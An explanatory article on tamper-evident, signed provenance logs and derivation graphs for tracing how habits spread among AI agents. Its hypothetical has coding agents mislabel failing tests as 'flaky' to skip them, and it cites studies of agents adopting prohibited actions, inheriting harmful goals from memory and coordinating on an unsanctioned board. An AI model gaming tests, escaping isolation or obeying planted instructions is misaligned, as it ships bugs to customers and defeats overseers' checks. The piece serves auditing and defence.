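# Tamper-evident provenance logs for tracing how AI agents' norms and memories arose

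## Agents, memories, norms and the records they leave

A provenance record states who produced a text or an action, when, and from what earlier material. A log of such records is tamper-evident if anyone who checks it can detect later changes to its entries, even though the log doesn't prevent them. Banks and software companies have kept protected logs for decades. Applying the idea to AI agents is newer, and is prompted by companies now running agents in groups whose members send each other messages, leave notes for later and pick up one another's ways of working. When a bad habit appears in such a group, someone has to find out where it came from. This became a practical question in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another shared an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*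 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed their own coordination norms there.

### What an agent is made of

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model's responses depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A model on its own has no memory between calls. It answers one prompt and stops, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles the model's input, carries out tool calls (actions specified in the model's output, such as running a command or opening a file), feeds back the results and determines when to stop. The model and harness, running together in a loop, make an agent. Thousands of agents can use the same model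 at once, with identical weights but different input text.

That text is the context. It holds the instructions, the task, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls, and beyond its weights the model has nothing else to go on. Anything an agent will need next week has to sit in a store outside the model, from which the harness can put it back into the context. The store is the agent's memory, and each text in it is a memory entry. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, writes the arrangement as a formula, which with *From Storage to Experience* (2026)'s notation slightly simplified is

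a ~ π(a | I, o, m; θ), where m = Retrieve(M, o).

The next action, a, is a random draw from a probability distribution π that depends on the weights θ, the standing instructions I, the latest observation o, and m, the entries retrieved from the memory store M. These four terms are a checklist for tracing a habit, because a lasting change in behaviour has to come in through one of them. The weights stay the same while the agent works, and *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) states explicitly that stored memory affects behaviour through retrieval without changing θ. An operator who deletes a memory entry therefore ends its influence on later contexts, provided no copy survives elsewhere, but cannot remove a habit in the weights this way.

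Memory systems usually change entries after writing them. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a life cycle in which systems build entries by summarising conversations and documents, then compress them, remove duplicates, settle conflicts, merge some into broader statements and forget others. Commercial products do this across groups of agents. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service in which several agents can share one store. Anthropic cites a 97% cut in first-pass errors at the Japanese company Rakuten, so firms have good reason to want shared memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes and workflows that agents converge on, and rewrites the entries, with or without a developer's approval.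 This process will presumably also record some bad workflows and pass them on to every agent that shares the store.

The main record an agent leaves is the transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of one run, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, and distinguishes it from the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent can end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

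### Five agents and a failing test

Suppose a software firm runs five agents, A to E, all on one model. They write code, and every change has to pass a set of automatic tests. Some tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same version of the code. Ignoring flaky tests is normal practice. For example, the automated repair agent in *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026), which describes program repair at Google, skips failing tests already known to be flaky.

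Agent A, stuck on a failing test, posts a message on the firm's shared channel saying that failing tests can be marked "flaky" and skipped. Between sessions, agent B's memory process merges A's message, a test log in which one test failed and then passed on unchanged code, and an old note about slow test machines into one memory entry. The entry amounts to "intermittent failures are common here, so mark them flaky and carry on". Agent C retrieves the entry the next time a test fails, skips the test, makes a habit of it and tells agent D to do the same. Agent E also begins marking failing tests as flaky, though it has read neither A's message nor B's entry, and no other agent has told it anything.

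Some weeks later, bugs are reaching customers because failing tests were labelled "flaky" and skipped, and an engineer wants to know how this began. A small change in wording was enough to turn skipping tests that are known to be flaky into calling tests flaky in order to skip them. B's entry also looks better supported than A's message did, because it includes material from a real test log.

### Message, memory, training

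D picked up the habit from a message. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes originating a bad strategy from adopting one that another agent supplies, two events that are easy to confuse here. The researchers built 20 tasks in which an agent could take a prohibited action, and ran them on four model set-ups. Given the normal task, agents took the prohibited action in 0–5% of runs. When the context included a fragment of unsafe work already under way and the agent was told to continue, the rate rose to 40–95%, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harm directly. A modified model had produced those fragments, and the recipients met them as work in progress, so an ordinary tip from another agent may well have less influence. Still, an agent that would almost never invent a shortcut can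 be quite ready to follow one. Wu and colleagues also insist that exposure alone is not enough, since the recipient has to act on what it has read.

C got the habit from a retrieved memory. A memory differs from a message mostly in timing. The agent that wrote it may have stopped running long ago, and the retrieval step tends to bring up an entry about failing tests when a test fails. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) shows that a well-behaved agent can inherit and act on a harmful goal that an earlier agent left in memory.

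Agents can also acquire tendencies through training, which message logs do not cover. Training changes a model's weights, and a tendency stored in the weights is called a disposition. In one harmless case, ChatGPT's models began mentioning goblins in their answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. According to The Decoder's news report *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. Even a complete log of the conversations that mentioned goblins would not have included the training reward.

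Agents' own work can also become training data. Hugging Face notes that complete agent runs with their scores are the raw data for reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards good results. If the developer of the firm's model trained it on runs in which skipping a test earned a passing score, all five agents started out inclined towards the habit, and E did not need to learn it from another agent. Some traits may pass through data that never mentions them. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers tell one model to be obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and train a second model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes says it loves cats. Researchers still dispute how general the effect is, as the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) indicates (LoRA is a low-compute training method that adjusts a small add-on to the weights).

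The routes by which agents acquire norms and memories differ greatly in the records they leave. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, memory stored outside the model's weights gives the strongest support for provenance and deletion logs, while auditing and deletion are least well supported for memory stored in the weights.

### When a habit is a norm

A norm is a regular way of behaving that members of a group follow and expect of one another. A convention is a norm that could just as well have been different, such as driving on the left. The part about expectations is hard to apply to software because nobody knows what a model expects in the human sense. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) offers a definition that needs no psychology. It requires a regularity in a community's behaviour that meets two conditions. First, the members must maintain it socially, which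 requires that they can affect one another, act as if something is at stake for them, and can reward or penalise one another through that stake. Second, other communities in similar conditions could have settled on a different regularity.

Much that looks like a norm fails this test. Animals in dry country all drink at the same water hole, and the landscape is enough to explain it. Similarly, agents may each learn separately that the same response works best, unaffected by whether the others conform. E's habit may have arisen this way, with the same model finding the same workaround for the same problem. Whether A, C and D share a norm in the strict sense depends on how they treat an agent that stops to investigate a failure, which the story doesn't specify. If C complains whenever D holds up a change to look into a failing test, the habit has social support. If nobody reacts either way,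 the three agents merely have the same habit, which two of them copied.

Anagnou and Salge propose to settle such cases experimentally, by removing the agents' means of rewarding and penalising one another and watching whether the regularity disappears. They suggest doing this with logs from deployed systems as well, by reconstructing a group's state at a given moment and replaying it with the channels between agents cut. They also distinguish stakes that exist only in the context, such as an instruction to finish changes by Friday, from stakes that training has left in the weights, such as a general eagerness to please. Cutting the channels would leave both kinds in place, so if the skipping continued, the investigator would look for the cause in the instructions and the training.

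A norm has drifted when it has moved away from what the agents' operators want, whether or not any agent intended the change. This firm wanted its agents to skip only tests known to be flaky, but they came to skip tests in general.

### Who wrote it, what it came from, why it spread

The engineer's "how did this begin?" contains several questions, and a record that answers one may be useless for another.

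A harness can log who wrote each entry at the time of writing, and products already do this. Anthropic provides an audit log that shows developers which agent and which session a memory came from. Such a log would show that B wrote the entry that misled C, but this would not help the engineer much, because the advice to skip tests did not start with B.

To find out what the entry was derived from, the engineer needs its lineage, the chain of derivations that leads back to A's message, the test log and the old note. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, treats provenance as a graph with different types of links. One type records that an agent used a text, which the harness can simply log. Another records that one text's content is a transformation of another's. B's process certainly had the old note in its context,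 but the engineer has to compare the note with the entry to tell whether any of the note's content survives there.

Explaining why the practice spread requires knowing whether C would have skipped the test without the entry, and even a complete log cannot show that. Wang and colleagues class such links as inferred, and the way to establish them is to remove the suspected cause and run the agent again. Order in time is not enough, since E started after C but not because of C. C's own explanation is weaker evidence still, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions.

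Knowing who wrote a claim also explains little about why other agents adopted it. In the experiments in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), adoption depended on the claim's plausibility, its source's reliability, and the agent's persona and prior beliefs. A's tip was plausible, and the model's training data very likely included real flaky tests, which may matter more to the outcome than who posted the tip. In the same experiments, it was harder to dislodge a belief once it was established in a population than to prevent it from taking hold. The engineer could find A's message and delete B's entry, and C and D could still pass the habit on.

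All of this assumes that nobody has altered the records since the harness wrote them. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or other tamper-evidence in the descriptions of logging and provenance systems they reviewed, so anyone relying on a trace has to trust the party holding it.

Researchers disagree about where to put the effort. Some propose signing every message, memory write and tool call as it happens, so that nobody can quietly rewrite what A posted or what B stored. Others would start by recording what each entry was derived from, because a signature on B's entry is of limited use unless the record also lists the three texts that went into it. Those who suspect the model's weights would examine its training data and rewards instead of the messages, since E's habit may have come from there. Sceptics argue that some norms grow out of many small interactions and have no origin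 for a log to reveal. Advocates of live auditing would rather spend the money on catching C's first skipped test before C tells D.

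## The case for signed records that agents cannot rewrite

The engineer looks up agent A's message in the channel's history and finds that it reads "tests known to be flaky can be skipped", which was the firm's policy all along. Either A posted something harmless and B's memory process garbled it, or somebody reworded A's message after the bugs were found. The engineer can't tell which from an ordinary log, because its administrators and any agent with write access can edit it. The firm itself may prefer one of the two explanations if a customer is threatening to sue.

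Supporters of signed records argue that comparing texts, or rerunning agents with one input removed, gives a wrong answer if somebody has altered the texts or inputs. An investigator can run either test years later if the records survive, but the records have to be signed when they are made, because a signature added to last month's log today only shows what the log contained today. The cryptography is decades old and takes little enough computation to run on every action, before anyone knows which actions will matter.

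### Hashes, chains and anchors

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Most importantly here, nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same hash (Haber and Stornetta, 1991, *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*). Someone who holds only the hash can therefore check later whether a text is the original, without keeping a copy.

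A hash chain extends this to a whole log. The logger computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Suppose the firm's log has 1,000 entries and A's message is entry 12. If somebody rewords the message, the stored h(12) no longer matches it. The forger can replace h(12), but the logger computed h(13) from the old h(12), so the forger must replace that too, along with every later hash. A computer can recompute all 989 hashes in a fraction of a second, which leaves a consistent log with a false entry 12.

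A hash chain alone catches only forgers who don't recompute the hashes after their edit. Catching a more careful forger requires an anchor, a copy of h(1000) held by someone the forger doesn't control. The recomputed chain ends in a different value from the anchor, and making the two match would require finding two texts with the same hash. One 32-byte anchor protects only the entries up to entry 1000. A mismatch shows only that something changed, so the engineer needs earlier anchors or an untouched copy of the log to find out what.

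Haber and Stornetta designed a scheme for a time-stamping service, a company that certifies when a document existed. They modelled it on the laboratory notebook, which has numbered, sewn-in pages and no gaps between entries. A customer sends in the hash of a document. The service returns a signed certificate that includes details of the previous customer's request, and later tells the customer who came next. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the neighbouring customers for theirs. The service can't insert a new document into last year's sequence, because customers already hold that year's certificates. It could cheat only by inventing a chain of fake certificates "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger".

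Anchoring the chain to a widely published hash prevents that trick. The company Surety has used the scheme since 1995 and prints its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), so a fake chain would have to end in a value that libraries already hold on paper. Companies that run agents need an outside anchor too. For the claim "our logs are complete and tamper-proof", Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks for the chain to be checked against a checkpoint that another party holds. In Zhao's worked example, a firm has signed and chained its agent's log but given no outsider a checkpoint, which Zhao lists as a gap to fix.

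### Checking one entry among a billion

To check entry 12 against h(1000), an auditor has to go through every hash in between. This gets slow in a big log, and it may expose more of the log than the auditor should see. A Merkle tree solves both problems by arranging the hashes as a knockout tournament. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains, the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), define it exactly:

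root(one entry d) = H(0, d)

root(n entries) = H(1, root(first k entries), root(the rest))

where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

To prove that entry 3 is in a log of seven entries, numbered 0 to 6, the logger gives the auditor an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: the hash of entry 2, the hash covering entries 0 and 1, and the hash covering entries 4 to 6. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the anchored root. The proof's length grows with the number of levels in the hash tree, so a log of 2^30 entries, a little over a billion, requires 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

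A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to a log, not changed or removed. Suppose the auditor noted the root when the log had four entries, and it now has seven. The logger supplies one hash covering the three new entries. If combining the old root with this hash gives the new root, the first four entries have not changed. Other sizes can need more hashes, but for a log that now has n entries the maximum is log2(n) rounded up, plus one, which is 31 for a billion entries.

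*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a tree instead of a hash chain, which makes proofs much smaller. In a log of 80 million events, proving that one event was present could take an 800 MB extract from a hash chain, but 3 KB from the tree. Unlike designs that trust whoever runs the log, this one treats the logger as "totally untrusted" and requires it to answer challenges from auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible. A log nobody checks is therefore not tamper-evident, however good its mathematics, because an operator who knows which entries will never be audited can change them undetected.

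The largest practical test of these ideas has been Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, which browsers use to check which encryption key belongs to which site. If an authority issues a false certificate for a bank, the bank can find it in the logs, though the logs don't prevent the mistake. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log can still show one history to some users and another to the rest, with both passing every test. To detect this, Crosby and Wallach propose that clients pass the signed roots they receive to several auditors, who compare them. A firm that showed one version of its log to a regulator and another to a customer would be caught as soon as the two compared roots.

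### Signatures and evolving keys

A hash shows that a text is unchanged but not who produced it, because anyone can compute one. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer makes the signature from the text and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if anyone alters the text or the signature.

If an intruder steals the private key, they can sign anything, including false entries with old dates. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), found a way to protect the entries written before the theft. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A(0), which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it does three things:

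1. It extends a hash chain with the encrypted entry, giving Y(j).
2. It computes a tag from Y(j) and the current key A(j), which only someone with that key could produce.
3. It computes the next key, A(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A(j)), and erases A(j) for good.

An intruder who arrives after entry t finds only the key A(t+1). Hash functions can't feasibly be reversed, so the intruder can't compute A(t) or make a valid tag for any earlier entry. The trusted machine stores A(0), so it can compute every later key and check the whole log. Only holders of the secret can check the tags, a drawback that *Logcrypt* (Holt, 2006) addressed by adding signatures the public can check.

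Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder who controls the machine can make it write anything, and that cryptography can't prevent the deletion of entries. It can reveal that entries are missing, but only if the machine eventually contacts the trusted machine. They also point out that a machine with a reliable, fast connection can simply send each entry to another machine as it is written. Most commercial agents have such a connection, so evolving keys matter mainly for agents working offline or in a sealed test environment.

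One of their extensions suits groups of agents better. Two logging machines exchange their latest chain values, and each records the other's in its own log. After that, anyone who wants to rewrite one log has to rewrite both. Agents that message each other often could do this in every message with almost no overhead. The exchange would add little at a firm where one administrator controls all five logs, so it would mainly be useful between agents that belong to different companies.

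### Whose key is it?

A signature identifies a key, but it isn't obvious what the key should stand for when the signer is an AI agent. All five agents in the example run on one model, so a key belonging to the model would not help the engineer tell A from E. A key belonging to the firm would identify who is legally answerable but not which agent acted. A key belonging to the harness would identify only the harness, and one harness process may run hundreds of agents.

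The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, is working towards keys for running copies of agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a "workload", which *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2024) defines as "a running instance of software executing for a specific purpose". Each agent gets exactly one identifier and a credential that ties a key to it. Credentials must have an expiry date and should be short-lived. The drafters deliberately invent as little as possible, and the minutes of a June meeting, the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record Pieter Kasselman's remark that "AI is software". A working group adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft in September 2026, but it is still a work in progress and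 is not binding.

Unlike a human signatory, software can be copied. If the firm copies agent A and its key while A is running, both agents will sign as A, and no signature can show which one made it. The firm can prevent this by issuing a new credential to every copy as it starts and keeping private keys in hardware that doesn't release them, which Kasselman and colleagues recommend but don't require. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF for a standard log format, has a stricter rule for agents that split into parallel runs. No two records may link to the same predecessor, so each branch needs its own session, which the parent's log must reference.

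Restarting causes the opposite problem. Agent B may stop on Monday and restart on Tuesday with a new key but the same memory store, which makes it the same agent for the purpose of tracing a habit. It could also keep its identifier through a model upgrade that changed its dispositions. Sharif recommends an identifier that survives restarts, requires the agent's software version in each record, and makes the name of the model optional. For tracing a habit, each record should have to name both the model and the memory store. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether agents A and E share a model or memory store as well as an employer.

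Delegation is better covered. When an agent acts for a person, Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in the "client_id" field of the access token (the digital pass that the agent presents to a tool) and the person's name in the "sub" (subject) field. Sharif's format records which agent received a task, with a hash of the task's description. These fields record delegated authority, but norms can spread without it. When C told D to skip failing tests, it gave D no task or permission, so a delegation record would not include the exchange that spread the habit. The engineer would have to find it among ordinary messages.

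The model should not hold the signing key, no matter whose key it is. Kasselman and colleagues forbid this outright. A model works on the text in its context, so any key it can use must be in that text, and a stranger can plant an instruction in a web page or email telling the model to reveal it. If a model signs its own log, the signature also only backs the model's own account of events, which can leave things out. Agents in the July 2026 incident built their own signing scheme, but an investigator needs signatures from a party the agents don't control. Sharif allows agents to write their own records only at the lowest levels of trust. Above those levels, a separate component, such as a gateway program that the agents' traffic passes through, should write the records and sign them with its own key.

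### Signing A's message

Suppose the firm installs such a gateway between its agents and the shared channel. When A posts its tip, the gateway writes a record with A's identifier, the session, the model version, the time, the full text and the hash of the previous record. It signs the record, and every hour it sends the latest hash to an outside auditor.

If the signature is valid, somebody with the gateway's private key signed exactly this text with exactly these labels. If the chain also leads to a value the auditor holds, the record existed by that hour. To conclude that A posted the message, the engineer must also assume that nobody had stolen the gateway's key and that the gateway matched sessions to agents correctly. Under those assumptions, the signed text solves the opening puzzle. If it reads "failing tests can be marked 'flaky' and skipped", somebody has edited the channel's history.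 Nobody can falsely attribute the wording to A, and the firm can't disown it.

The signature does not show where A got the shortcut or whether the message influenced B or C, and it provides no evidence about messages that bypassed the gateway.

A firm could also follow the drafts exactly and still record less than this. The audit fields that Kasselman and colleagues require include the agent, the tool, the action requested and whether it was allowed, but, as Zhao points out, not the action's arguments, which contain the wording of A's message. Sharif's format includes a hash of the arguments but bans the raw text from the log to protect privacy. The firm therefore has to store the text elsewhere, or it will have only the hash.

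### Two designs for agents

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, combines signed records with supervision while the agent works. The operator first writes a structured file of the agent's goals, forbidden actions, policies, and thresholds for extra checks. A wrapper then intercepts each tool call, hashes the arguments, forwards the call, hashes the result, and passes everything to a separate signing service. The service returns a receipt:

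R = ⟨id, tool, hash of arguments, hash of result, time, signature⟩

Small "audit agents" read the receipts and score how well the actions fit the file. They use fixed rules, a trained classifier and a comparison of the agent's explanations with its goals. If the score falls below a threshold, the system challenges the agent to justify itself, signs and stores the answer, and can pause the agent or block its tools.

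Gupta ran 150 test episodes with small models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The full system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 for simple log monitoring and 35.4 with no verifier. Removing the signing layer slowed detection by 13.4 seconds, more than removing any other part. The paper's text and results table disagree, so these numbers need caution. The gain over log monitoring is 12.4% in the text but 45% when calculated from the table, and the false-alarm rate is under 7% in the text but 9% in the table. Gupta also defines traceability as the share of episodes in which signed receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of events, so it is odd that the baseline with no verifier scores 0.62, against 0.85 for the full system.

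For tracing norms, the receipt has a more basic gap, because it contains neither the agent's name nor the hash of the previous receipt. If agents A to E shared one signing service, their receipts wouldn't show which agent each one belonged to. Somebody could also delete a receipt without invalidating any other signature, and the deletion would show only if the id numbers were consecutive.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, fill both gaps and leave out the supervision. Their recorder writes one event per action with eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks applied, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, which sources the agent had consumed, which software versions were loaded, and which agent had asked for the action. It converts the event to a standard sequence of bytes, because the same data written in a different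 order would give a different hash, and adds it to a hash chain. Every 100 events (an "epoch") it builds a Merkle tree with root M(t) and links this to the epoch before:

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

It then publishes the 32 bytes of R(t) as the anchor on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep. The operator keeps the events and can encrypt them and disclose them one at a time. An auditor who receives an event and its inclusion proof can check the event against the blockchain without trusting the operator.

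On simulated workloads of 10,000 events, recording took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging. Publishing the anchors for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network. The researchers then tampered with the log at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only changes to the final entry because no later entry followed to reveal them. Adding the Merkle trees raised both figures to ten of ten. When the researchers instead recorded a second, internally consistent history, only the anchors detected it, and they did so in every case.

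That last result is the one to rely on, because the forger in the editing test changed an entry but left the later hashes as they were. A forger who controlled the machine would have no reason to do that. If the forger recomputes the hashes, only the anchor can expose the change, and it protects only what the recorder has already published. At one event per second and 100 events per epoch, an intruder can rewrite up to 100 seconds of recent history.

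A blockchain is not always the right place for the anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that chained logs on write-once storage are enough for a firm investigating itself, and that a time-stamping authority may be cheaper where both sides already trust one. They argue for a blockchain in disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral third party, but they did not test the alternatives against each other.

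They also measured how easily an investigator can find the right record. In a simulated attack, a text search of the plain log for safety-check results returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the recorder's fields returned just the correct one. The improvement came from the fields, so an unsigned log with the same fields would have done as well. The engineer looking for the start of a habit would need that kind of search to find the relevant record before checking its signature.

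## The case for recording what each memory and message was derived from

Suppose the firm's gateway signs memory entries as well as messages. The engineer now has two authentic records, A's message from Tuesday afternoon and the entry B's memory process wrote that night, but neither refers to the other. Any of the several thousand records between them could contain the text that B's entry came from. Searching for similar wording may not help, because B's process reworded its sources.

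The harness could have made this search unnecessary by listing A's message, the test log and the old note in the record of the new entry. It had just given the model all three, so listing them would have taken almost no extra work. People who favour this approach want investigators to have a graph that links each text to the step that wrote it and the steps that read it, instead of a list of signed events.

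### Entities, activities and agents

The standard vocabulary for such graphs predates AI agents. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards consortium W3C, uses three types of node to describe the history of anything from a web page to a second-hand car. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a message. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or running software. The links between nodes have names such as "used", "wasGeneratedBy", "wasDerivedFrom" and "actedOnBehalfOf". The last covers delegation, where whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

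In these terms, B's nightly memory process is an activity that used three entities and generated a fourth, but the fourth doesn't necessarily derive from all three. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. W3C's 2013 standard deliberately leaves open how to establish derivation. That is the hardest question here, because one can check a painting by looking at the canvas, whereas a language model may have hundreds of texts in its context and draw on only two of them.

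*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends provenance records to AI agents. It records each model call as an activity linked to the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings. It also links each tool run to the model calls that informed it. Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, a physics model scores the possible settings and an AI agent picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision can spoil every layer above it. Someone who notices a strange decision at layer 2 can follow the links back to the prompt and response behind it, then forward to the later layers it affected.

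Souza and colleagues give example queries but no error rates. Their workflow also suits the method unusually well, because each decision has a few named inputs: the scores, the physics model's result and the previous decision. Coding agents that share a chat channel have much messier inputs.

### Nine kinds of link

Wang and colleagues extend W3C's vocabulary to nine relations, grouped by the kind of evidence that would establish each one.

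| Relation | When it holds | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness supplied a text to a step | Read the log |
| Generate | A step produced a text | Read the log |
| Update | A text replaced an earlier version in the same place | Read the log if the store keeps versions, otherwise match them up |
| Derive | One text's content is a transformation of another's | Compare the texts, or take the agent's word |
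| Trigger | The source caused the step to happen at all | Rerun without the source, or read the log if the harness started the step automatically |
| Depend-on | Without the source, the step would have gone differently | Rerun without the source, or track information flow |
| Support | One text gives good reason for a claim or action | Have someone judge the two texts |
| Contradict | Two texts cannot both be true | Have someone judge the two texts |
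| Invalidate | A later text, at least as authoritative, makes a claim, memory or planned step unusable | Have someone judge the texts, their dates and their authority |

The most important distinction for tracing habits is between what influenced an output and what supports it. A false memory can trigger an action without giving a good reason for it, and a document can support a claim even if no agent ever read it. B's entry shows why a graph needs both kinds of link. The test log gives some support to the first half of the entry, "intermittent failures are common here", but none to the second half, "mark them flaky and carry on", which is supported only by A's assertion. If the graph had only one kind of link, C's decision to skip a test would appear to be supported by a real test log.

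Because more detailed logging cannot reveal Depend-on or Support, Wang and colleagues would not record every token. They would instead put resources into making steps rerunnable and into a procedure for judging support with a threshold fixed in advance.

The main weakness of a graph built only from logs is that it counts every text in the context as used, so in a long session each new output has hundreds of possible parents. A search that follows every Use link back a few steps could return most of the firm's files. To get a shortlist, the engineer has to keep contexts small, compare texts or rerun steps.

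### What to record when text moves

Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that most logs cover prompts and tool calls, whereas many failures happen when the harness moves text between the working context, the full transcript, long-term memory and the outside environment. A move can let in unchecked content, lose information in rewriting, or restore an earlier state only partly. They want the harness to write a hash-chained record of each move, with the identifiers, hashes and trust labels of the input and output texts. One record's outputs are the next record's inputs, which links the records in the graph. As with signing, the harness should write these records rather than the model.

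**Context assembly and retrieval.** Shah and Kathrotia propose recording a hash of every rule file, tool description and retrieved memory that the harness puts into the context, along with the decision to admit each memory. Wang and colleagues would add the query that retrieved each memory and whether the memory was still valid. C's record would then show B's entry arriving alongside a failing test. The record should also list which written rules the harness enforces. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 84–96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the harness. The firm's rule about skipping only known flaky tests may also lack a matching control.

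When the context gets too long, the harness compacts it by replacing older parts with a summary. In one set of tests, compaction programs kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. If a summary dropped the firm's rule about flaky tests, an agent could start skipping tests without anyone having given it bad advice. An engineer searching for a harmful message would find none, because the cause would be the rule's omission from the summary. The record should therefore list which constraints and identifiers survived each compaction, and include a hash of the full transcript and a pointer to it.

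For each memory write, the record should identify the writer, list the source texts and label how much authority the new entry has. When memory systems merge entries, they tend to keep a claim but lose the limits on its source. This failure, called "authority collapse", occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted. B's process failed in much the same way when it turned one agent's tip into a general practice.

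**Delegation.** When one agent gives another a task, the record should include the task, the context and permissions passed with it, and the result returned. A delegation record would not include C's advice to D, but that advice counts as an observation, the researchers' term for text coming in from outside. The record of an observation includes its source.

After a mistake, the harness may roll files, transcript and memory back to an earlier state, and it should record which snapshot of each it restored. It should also record the state of the model's server, which stores in a "KV cache" its calculations for text it has already processed. In 25 of 63 audited cases, cached state from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision, even though the new request did not contain the abandoned text. An agent can therefore act on text that does not appear in the context its harness recorded.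 Many commercial model providers hide this state, and the harness can then only record that it is unknown.

Shah and Kathrotia show how the records fit together with a failure in five steps:

1. An agent reads a web page that contains a planted instruction.
2. The page is so long that it triggers compaction, and the summary omits a constraint the user had set.
3. The harness writes content from the page to memory.
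4. In a later session, the harness retrieves the entry and the agent takes a prohibited action.
5. The harness restores the workspace, but the server keeps its cached state from the session.

An auditor starts from the prohibited action and traces its inputs back through context assembly to the memory entry, and then to the web page. The compaction record shows the missing constraint, and the rollback record shows that nobody paired the restored workspace with a fresh cache. A log of tool calls would show a page visit in one session and a prohibited action in another, but nothing connecting them. The chain combines failures that other researchers have measured separately, and no benchmark yet tests them together.

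Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs, half of which had planted faults of six kinds. With the full records, a backward search found the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% using a log of tool calls alone. The figure fell to 48.3% without the fields that link texts to their sources, to 65.0% without the authorisation and cache fields, and to 83.3% without the record of what rewriting changed. The 98.3% is probably inflated, because the researchers planted the faults that they had designed the records to catch. The comparison between versions of the record is more informative, and it supports recording sources. However, none of the six kinds of fault was a habit passing from one agent to another.

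### Labels that travel with the text

The same links can stop some actions before they happen. Information-flow control, a security technique from the 1970s, attaches a label to each piece of data and computes a label for anything made from it. The simplest scheme for integrity has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. An operation called the join, written ⊔, combines them:

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

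U ⊔ U = U

A memory or message is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted. Confidentiality works similarly. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

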